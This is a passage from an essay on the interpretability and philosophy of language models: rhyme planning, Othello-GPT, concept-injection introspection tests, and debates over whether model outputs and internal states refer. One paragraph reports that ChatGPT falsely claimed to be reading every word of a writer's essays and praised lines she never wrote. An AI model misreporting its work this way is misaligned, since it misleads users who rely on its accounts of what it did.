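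| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

No model except the largest Gemma scored above 7% at the line break, although probes could read information about the coming rhyme there in the largest model of every family. Qwen and Llama had the information at the line break but evidently didn't rely on it. A probe alone can't show whether a model uses the information. In the largest Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. These five heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the whole state at the best single layer.

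Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, so their percentages are rough. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, this Gemma and an older one with 9 billion weights. So the results of the two papers agree on where the rhyme is held, though their conclusions differ.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give another example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. They gave it the line "The soldier marched into the night". A state for "fight" was active at the start of the second line, which Sonnet ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the state for "fight" with one for "light", Sonnet wrote "the morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

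So at least some models choose a rhyme before they start a line and write towards it, while others rhyme quite well with little or no planning. None of these experiments found planning over a stretch much longer than a line of verse. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan, Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models are under less pressure to plan when training supplies the correct earlier words. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models plan more than base models, which fits this expectation but doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

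### Keeping track of a board

A model might also represent something that the text never states, such as the position in a game. The best-known test uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model called Othello-GPT on lists of legal moves, such as "D3" followed by "C5". The lists contained neither the rules nor a picture of the board. A record of which discs were where would help the model predict which moves could come next.

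Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues then changed those states so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the representations are, as Ma and Rui put it, linear and can be manipulated, so a very simple probe can read them if it classifies discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The probe's simplicity matters because a complicated one might compute the position from traces of the moves.

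*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, an analysis from 2024, suggests that the model works out the state of the board using many local rules. One rule might apply only when somebody has just played on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are full. The model may have no general procedure for turning over discs.

This doesn't undo the earlier result, since the model still uses the board it has pieced together. But a patchwork of rules is likely to fail in positions that the rules happen not to cover, and a correct board in ordinary games is weak evidence that the model has worked out how Othello works. (Whether such a state is *about* a board is a question for philosophers.)

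### Reporting a planted concept

Language models can be wrong when they describe their own thinking. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text by people who add that way. Nisbett and Wilson's students made a similar mistake when they said they had named Tide because their mothers used it.

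In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested a model's reports about its inner states by inserting a state whose content he knew. To create a state for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it noticed one.

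A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model pushed to talk about bread, for example, will eventually do so, and could then infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't simply making it more likely to say yes to any question.

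But most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. None of the base models he tested reported injected thoughts more often when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

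Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and they too attribute the ability largely to post-training. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent check. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and doubt that the models can read their own states in much detail. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it. They often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple", and wrong guesses came sooner than right ones.

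Lindsey's own results hint at this. Random numbers that stood for no concept triggered a detection in nine of 100 trials, though only at a higher strength, and the words the model then named followed no pattern. So part of the ability may be closer to detecting a disturbance than to reading one's own thoughts. Detection alone can't account for Opus 4.1's successes, which also required naming the right concept.

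Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activity while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it invented a reason for thinking of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have this effect.

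In the Swedish experiment with swapped words, speakers also accepted many words they hadn't chosen, relying on what they heard. Although the forced word was in Opus 4.1's text, the model usually rejected it unless its earlier activity matched the word. So the model was checking the word against a record of what it had been about to produce. This counts against the idea that a model can judge its output only by rereading it. It doesn't show that the model had intended anything in a fuller sense, because being about to produce a word involves much less than meaning something by it.

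### States that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the states that make such reports possible. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to a hidden state at one layer affects what the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. For a layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

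where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's state at that position or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over positions and a thousand texts. Combined with the model's own last step, which turns states into word probabilities, this gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because it picks out states that tend to make a word sayable in general, not just in one text.

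When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said it had thought of rugby. In similar tests across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that this is partly built in, because they chose the directions for their effect on the model's output. The results for reasoning are less expected. Sonnet completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the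 time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to have used the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animal, the middle step, took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This makes it less likely that the "ant" direction worked only because it contained some trace of "6".

The lens can also show that a model, while predicting the next token, is working on something unconnected to the text it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", which is what the model wrote.

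Much of Sonnet's ordinary writing doesn't depend on these states. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked these states altogether, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

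Continuing a text and reasoning about it therefore rely on partly different activity in the same network, so a good account of how a model continues text could leave out how it reasons. This loosely resembles people who lose their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic, although the model's loss is in reasoning rather than language. However, the lens finds only states that correspond to single tokens.

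The method also fails fairly often. The researchers tested whether the same exchange would work in different kinds of questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Of 192 exchanges, 76 produced the matching answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchanges. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that the lens had barely detected. Either the model handles those concepts in some other way or the lens misses the states the model uses for them.

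Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to the global workspace in a neuroscientific theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They concede that the theory relies on loops of activity between brain regions, while a model's computation for each token runs in one direction through the layers. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether language models have subjective experience.

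Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company invited outside responses, which it introduces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. They were well placed to question the report because they are two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, but the exchange was not an independent repetition of the experiments.

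### Likely words still distort answers

Models still show the effects of their training on word probabilities. Small versions of Qwen-3 write "a" where "an" is needed, and models that can't identify an injected thought guess "apple". Thomas McCoy and colleagues found the same bias towards likely words in *Embers of Autoregression*, where they tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

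People also read likely words faster, so sensitivity to probability doesn't by itself separate models from people. But a person can decode this cipher mechanically, letter by letter, without guessing. GPT-4 was evidently relying in part on which words the message was likely to contain.

In late 2024, McCoy's group repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model did far better, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. Because o1 is now two years old, these figures are a poor guide to how strongly probability affects accuracy in current reasoning models.

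## Arguments about aboutness: do a model's words and states refer to the world?

When Anthropic's researchers replaced a state they had labelled "spider" with one they had labelled "ant", Claude changed its answer about the animal's number of legs from 8 to 6. The researchers chose those labels, so the experiment leaves open whether the state was about spiders, about the word "spider", or about nothing.

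People raise the same doubt about the words a chatbot prints, but the answer could be different, so deciding whether a model's words refer to the world settles little about whether its states do. The words on a railway station display can refer to the 9.15 train to Leeds although nothing inside the display has thoughts about Leeds. A dog can presumably think about a cat without having a word for one.

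### An argument that chatbots' sentences mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the claim in their title from two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models can't have intentions and beliefs of that kind.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else in the room can see that it is a cricket bat. They naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that reading she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which of two unrelated words spelled "bat" she used, even though nobody else in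 the room understood her that way.

Most words are less ambiguous than "bat", so the argument has to be more general to cover them. Any string of sounds could have meant something else, and it gets its meaning only from a community's conventions. But a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and which English Sita is speaking depends on her. She can't mean just anything, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car.

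None of this requires Sita to think about conventions. In their account, her intention to talk about the animal consists in her thought of the animal leading her to speak. They also allow that she can borrow a meaning. If she overhears the sentence without knowing which sense of "bat" the speaker meant, and reports that "someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", the first speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report.

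The second premise rests on how models process text. Tokens needn't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whether the writer means the animal or the club. Training is about predicting tokens at every stage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are beliefs about which tokens go together. In their example, a person named Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she remembers a subway line and names it. They say a model has no memories of either place, only of sequences of tokens.

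They explain the appearance of meaning as a useful pretence. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat can. The reader assumes "bat" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be silly. She may learn something true, but she is treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning.

The second premise is the weaker one. Only at the model's first layer does "bat" have the same list of numbers in every text. In later layers, the model's state at "bat" depends on whether it has just read about a cricket match or about caves. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) cite evidence that these later states distinguish the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an internal representation that leads to the output. Claude's "spider" state seems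 to qualify, unless it represents a token rather than an animal, in which case the premise depends on what such states are about.

Their argument is stronger when the text doesn't settle which kind of bat is meant. Suppose someone asks a model for a random sentence and it prints the one about the bat. It might then give a probability of 0.6 to a continuation about wings and 0.4 to one about cricket. Chance enters only when the sampler draws a token, so nothing may yet have determined which kind of bat the sentence was about. Sita could hardly say the sentence sincerely without having settled which kind she meant.

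### Meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Training scores whole texts and doesn't necessarily favour those that convey any particular claim. A person who intends to do something is also committed to doing it, which rules out some later options, while a system that maximises a score may not be committed to anything. On Grice's account, a speaker also aims to affect a particular hearer's mind, but the scores come from raters who aren't in the conversation.

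They reject the first premise instead, and their best evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. The quizmaster marks her wrong because her sentence is false rather than meaningless. The word "rats" had its ordinary meaning even though she never intended to use it.

According to Stone and Stojnić, which word a speaker utters depends on which stored item their language system selected and where that item came from. The sporting "racket" goes back through French to Arabic, while the "racket" that means noise imitates a sound. A language model also acquires items from human text and selects among them. So if Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it produces a true English sentence. Stone and Stojnić compare this with a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although the program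 doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language also settle what words like "she" and "that" refer to. These cases look harder, since people usually say that "she" refers to whoever the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If hearers were trying to work out what the speaker had in mind, they would easily settle on Thatcher, the only woman mentioned. Instead, they seem to follow a rule that matches the object of the second clause with the object of the first.

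But another of Stone and Stojnić's examples is harder to apply to a model. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz might be punishing Phil or joining in against Stanley. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two grammatical structures that share the same words. Something must still determine which structure a speaker produced, and for a person the obvious candidate is what she had in mind. A model would need some internal selection that plays the same role. They cite evidence that models select between word senses, but none that models select between structures like these.

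One could also object that the quiz contestant is a poor guide to chatbots because she usually means what she says. Perhaps words get their meaning from people who generally use them with intentions, even if a particular speaker sometimes doesn't. This may well be right, but accepting it means giving up the first premise, because if the intentions can be somebody else's, a chatbot's sentence can have a meaning even though the chatbot has no intentions.

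Stone and Stojnić also point out that critics of chatbots need the sentences to mean something. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays, and it replied that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. It hadn't opened them. Anybody who calls that reply false assumes that it had a meaning. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that it would have been false if a person had said it, but this is a roundabout way of describing a complaint that most users would make directly.)

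### Borrowed names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, focus on names. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, since Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

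Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This explanation relies on externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In his best-known argument for externalism, Hilary Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, an Earth speaker and her twin have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But her word refers to H₂O and her twin's to XYZ, because those are the liquids their respective communities have been talking about. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because she relies on people who know the difference.

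The argument that models have only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone can't determine what they refer to, leaves out where the strings came from. The people who wrote the training data were talking about things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it. It is enough only if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. They leave that question open, but note that a chatbot looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

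Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by citing Saul Kripke, who did much to establish externalism. According to Kripke, people who pick up a name have to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark therefore isn't referring to the emperor. Stone and Stojnić answer that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name with the same spelling. On either account, a language model that writes about Napoleon differs from the owner, because training has pushed it to keep using the name as its sources did, whether or not it intends to.

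### Names that a model invents

A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even if nobody meant to copy it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model's text could get its meaning in the same way. The comparison is difficult to apply because models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before.

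Lederman and Mahowald begin with simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Each word it prints still refers, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be an accident, like marks left in sand by the wind. A second program takes the same sentence from a text somebody wrote and replaces the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This is new and false, but it means something, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence. They argue that language models also preserve the intelligibility of their training text, since a model trained on gibberish would print gibberish.

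Then they raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre, but no earlier text used that name for him. An even clearer case would be a model that draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, since those parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

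If the model has no intentions, some person's intentions would presumably have to connect the name with Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- The raters in post-training might supply the connection, but they expect that base models could manage the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if another team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, its text would then mean nothing.
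- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program that produced the same prompt by chance would get the same story, apparently about the same man.
- The reader might supply the meaning, but this makes meaning too easy to come by. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, people could learn about the weather from it, and the frogs still wouldn't be speaking English.

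It would be simpler to suppose that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can say this. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and intentions that best explain its behaviour. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, its output may include statements that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Anyone can predict this by assuming that the model believes what it was told, but nobody can by working through billions of weights. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, which Lederman and Mahowald doubt that models have. They take the invented names as only some evidence of intentions, and have some sympathy with the alternative that such names don't refer.

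Stone and Stojnić deny that the name needs an intention. They think that if a friend played the same game and meant to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but got the facts wrong, the text would still be about Robespierre because it fits him. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Luke, whose description fitted Gödel while the name he used referred to Peano. "Marion Starlight" has no earlier history, which might explain the difference. But many people would say that the friend was talking about Barras and made mistakes, and on that view the friend's intention does matter.

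Invented names are a small part of what chatbots write. There is a good case that the ordinary words they use have meaning, but it supports only derived aboutness, which comes from the people who established the words. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Stone and Stojnić, distinguish whether a chatbot's words refer from whether the chatbot refers to anything by using them, so its words can be about the world without any thought behind them.

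### The Chinese room and the octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rulebook in English that tells him which characters to pass out in response to the ones passed in. The characters passed in are questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of them. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Better chatbots don't count against his argument, because it already assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

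The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

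This answer assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Critics point out that he might say in English that his favourite food is roast beef while the memorised rules produce the Chinese for "dumplings". It would then be natural to treat the rules as a second system, with views the man doesn't share and can't report. The thought experiment also leaves out the scale of the work. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a man doing one every second without sleeping would need over 2,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

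Searle replied that handling symbols according to their shapes can never by itself give them a meaning. Externalists can agree, since Chinese speakers wrote the characters in the room, which therefore have more than shapes. The word for "hamburger" that the man passes out may refer to hamburgers, as "Peano" did for Luke, even though the man understands nothing. So the thought experiment is about understanding and doesn't settle whether a chatbot's words refer to anything.

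Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) adapted the idea to systems that learn from text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts replying in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and wants to discuss how to build it, or asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful new advice because it has never seen a coconut, a stick or a bear, and so has never been able to connect the words with things.

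This prediction has not held up for current chatbots, which give sensible answers to such questions. But the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model's training data contains a vast amount of text about bears and sticks. Chatbots' success therefore doesn't settle whether good answers require a connection with things or can come from text alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), have no firm opinion about the octopus. (This is the philosopher Simon Goldstein, not the Goldstein of the podcast experiment.) They note that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists use observable effects to infer things too small to see. They suggest deciding whether it had thoughts about catapults by checking whether it meets the requirements of theories of representation, and they suggest the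 same test for a model.

### Five conditions for a state to be about something

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Their argument is about a model's internal activity, not its words.

**Information.** Smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state $r$ carries the information that $p$ if, given the right background conditions, $P(p \mid r) = 1$. Others require only that the state make $p$ more probable, so that $P(p \mid r) > P(p)$. Probes test for this weaker condition. Probes for Othello-GPT misread only 1.7% of squares, and Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that simple probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2, a model trained on text. Models clearly meet the condition, but so do tree rings, which carry information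 about past weather. Thoughts about fire also differ from smoke in that they can be mistaken.

**Causal effect.** The information must also influence what the system does. Experiments that edit internal states show this influence. Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, and replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude's internal state changed the number of legs in its answer. This condition rules out information that only an outsider uses, such as the age a botanist reads from a tree's rings.

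**Reasoning.** The states must combine in ways that make sense as thinking. One of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples is a small model that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first the model memorised the training sums and failed on new ones. After much more training, it solved new ones by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. On a clock with $n$ hours, the number $a$ has the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/n$, and the model could combine two angles by multiplication:

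$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b .$$

Other evidence counts against models. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on routes through New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. Models that had learned that A is B have failed to answer when asked about B. GPT-4o and similar models failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know. These models are old now. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the condition may be a matter of degree, and the evidence suggests that models meet it in some areas and to some extent.

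**Matching structure.** A map represents a country partly because the distances on the paper match the distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick found in 2022 that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, had something similar for colours. Given a few names for reds, each paired with its amounts of red, green and blue light, it could work out the amounts for blues. It could also work out directions from a few examples, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid.

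The model's success on the rotated grid shows that it had learned how the directions were related, but those relations fit a rotated world just as well as the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar argument about words. If the people who wrote the training data had spoken a language that looked like English but had very different meanings, training would have produced the same model. That is true only if their world differed too, since people who used "cat" for trains would write that the cat leaves at 9.15. An externalist can also accept the example and still hold that the model's words refer, just as Putnam's twins had matching beliefs about different liquids.

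On some theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and selection gives it that function. Toads, for example, have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection kept this state because it helped toads catch flies. These theories explain how a state can be mistaken. When a toad snaps at a pellet, its state has failed to perform the function it was selected for.

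Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's states in the same way, because it keeps whatever reduces the loss. They don't think it matters that genetic mutations are random and changes to weights aren't. Training surely gives a model's states functions of some kind, but it is difficult to say what they are.

### About the world or about text?

A base model's loss depends only on the documents it has to predict. If every document named Barcelona as the capital of Spain, a state that led the model to write "Barcelona" would produce correct predictions, even though the capital is Madrid. This is a reason to take seriously Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model's beliefs could only be about tokens.

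Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Pumping blood is a heart's function, even though it is also a means of keeping the animal alive. In the same way, a model's internal state could have the function of tracking how many legs spiders have, because that helps the model predict what people write about spiders.

They support this with an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues. A simple process moves at random between a few hidden states and outputs symbols that depend on its current state. A language model trained on the symbols never saw the hidden states, but its internal activity came to match the best possible estimate of the current state, given the symbols so far. Training on prediction can therefore favor models that track the cause of a text.

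But the immediate cause of human text is what the writer believes. If writers are right about spiders, a state that tracks spiders and a state that tracks opinions about spiders will predict text equally well. Othello-GPT doesn't help separate these possibilities either, since the listed moves determine the board.

The toad does better in this respect because its success depends on the fly itself. If it swallows a pellet, it goes hungry no matter how much the pellet looked like a fly. Training doesn't penalize a base model for repeating a mistake that everybody makes.

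However, writers don't all make the same mistakes, and facts affect many kinds of text. The shape of the Earth affects flight times, eclipse tables and sailors' logs as well as what people say about its shape. A model with a single, roughly correct account of the Earth and a separate record of who denies it would probably predict all these texts better than one that tracked only opinions. Training therefore probably favours the truth over a popular error to some degree. This effect is much weaker for a fact that affects few other texts, such as who proved a theorem.

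Post-training can make the toad comparison closer. When developers reward a model for writing a program that runs, a false belief about how the program works lowers its reward, even if every training document contains the same error. Rewards based on human ratings don't have this effect, since the model can do well by matching what the raters believe.

People also have many beliefs that they never test. A child who learns that Caesar crossed the Rubicon has a belief about Caesar, even if she gets a mark for repeating it and nothing in her life depends on him. A defender of the selection theory can say that her general ability to form beliefs evolved because it was useful to be right about food, danger and other people. A base model has no comparable history of dealing with things directly. If aboutness depends on selection, this is a real difference between people and base models, though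 training on results that can be checked reduces it.

Training on images also makes a model less dependent on what people have written about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein note that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process text and pictures together, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" produce related states. How a cat looks in a photograph doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of cats. Similarly, a model trained on photographs of black swans has some evidence that not all swans are white, even if the books it was trained on say they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remark that language models train on purely textual data is therefore out of date for many current systems.

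In 1980, Searle considered a similar proposal from critics, who suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know that they came from a camera. But a brain also receives only nerve signals. If a signal's origin can't help make a state be about a cat, it is hard to see how human vision could be about cats, unless brains have something that computers lack.

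Images don't directly help with thoughts about Peano or next Thursday, and people born blind can talk and think about colours. So vision is neither necessary nor enough for every kind of aboutness. Giving a model vision mainly removes the objection that its only connection with ordinary objects is through what people have written.

### Whether aboutness needs experience

In work from around 1990, Searle argued that a state is about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, even though any glass that satisfies one desire satisfies the other. Searle held that facts about neurons and behaviour can't capture this difference, because the difference lies in how the water seems to the man.

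A behavioural difference is easy to find, though. If someone offers the man one bottle labelled "water" and another labelled "H₂O", he will take the first. Searle would have to say that no amount of such evidence could settle what the man wanted.

Philosophers who defend phenomenal intentionality make a related claim, that the most basic kind of aboutness comes from felt experience. When a woman sees a red cup in front of her, the experience itself determines that it is accurate only if a red cup is there. Nobody needs to interpret the experience or investigate its evolutionary history to know this. A tree ring has no felt experience, which might explain why it doesn't seem to be about the weather the way a memory of a storm is.

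The main objection is that many states seem to be about things without being conscious. Ann still believes that Madrid is in Spain during dreamless sleep. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in one area, yet guess much better than chance about objects there. Searle could accept that Ann's belief is about Madrid because she could bring it to mind when she woke up. But he had to treat processes that can never become conscious as mere brain activity, which is hard to accept because psychologists explain a good deal of vision and language through unconscious states that represent edges, distances or grammatical structure.

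Twin Earth is also a problem for this view, because the twins could have exactly the same experiences of their rivers while thinking about different liquids. Experience therefore can't determine everything a thought is about. Defenders usually reply that experience provides one kind of content and the environment another.

If original aboutness requires experience, and language models have none, then nothing in them is about anything in its own right. Probes and steering would show how a model processes information, but the model would have only derived aboutness, however well its states met Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein focus on theories that explain representation in physical terms, because they think it is difficult to say whether an AI could have the felt properties that the other theories require.

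If models have experience, they might have original aboutness, but researchers' labels for their states could still be wrong. A model could feel something whenever the state labeled "spider" was active, and the feeling might have nothing to do with spiders. Researchers have not agreed on a test for experience in a language model.

### Which theories separate models from people

| What aboutness depends on | Does it separate models from people? |
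|---|---|
| Words: convention and history | No, except perhaps for names that a model invents |
| Words: the intentions of whoever produces them | Yes, unless a model has states that are about things and lead to its words |
| States: information, causal effect and matching structure | No |
| States: sensible reasoning | By degree, and less as models improve |
| States: selection | Partly for base models, and less after training on checked results or images |
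| States: the best explanation of behaviour | Only if beliefs and desires explain models' behaviour badly |
| States: felt experience | Yes if models have no experience, and otherwise perhaps not |

Producing text one token at a time makes no difference in any of these theories. Training on prediction matters in the selection theory, but only because of what the training rewards. Under the experience-based theory, a next-word predictor with the right feelings would have original aboutness, while any machine without feelings would lack it, even if it planned every sentence before starting.

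The physical theories give reason to say that some states in current models are about things in the world, at least where facts leave many traces in text or where results were checked during training. The conclusion is modest, since Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. A model can also have a state that is about spiders without wanting anyone to know about them.

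## Desires and plans: what speaking for a reason requires

When Ann tells Ben that the milk is off, her reason is that she wants him not to drink it and believes these words will tell him it is off. A language model might have states that are about milk and still print "The milk is off" for no reason of its own.

Philosophers use "intention" for both a person's aim in acting and what a person plans to do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson first explained an aim as a desire paired with a belief, much like in the milk example, but later accepted that this account leaves out intentions for the future. A critic can intend to review a book before she has opened it, when there is no action yet to explain. Desires and plans therefore need separate treatment, and a model might have one without the other.

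### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires

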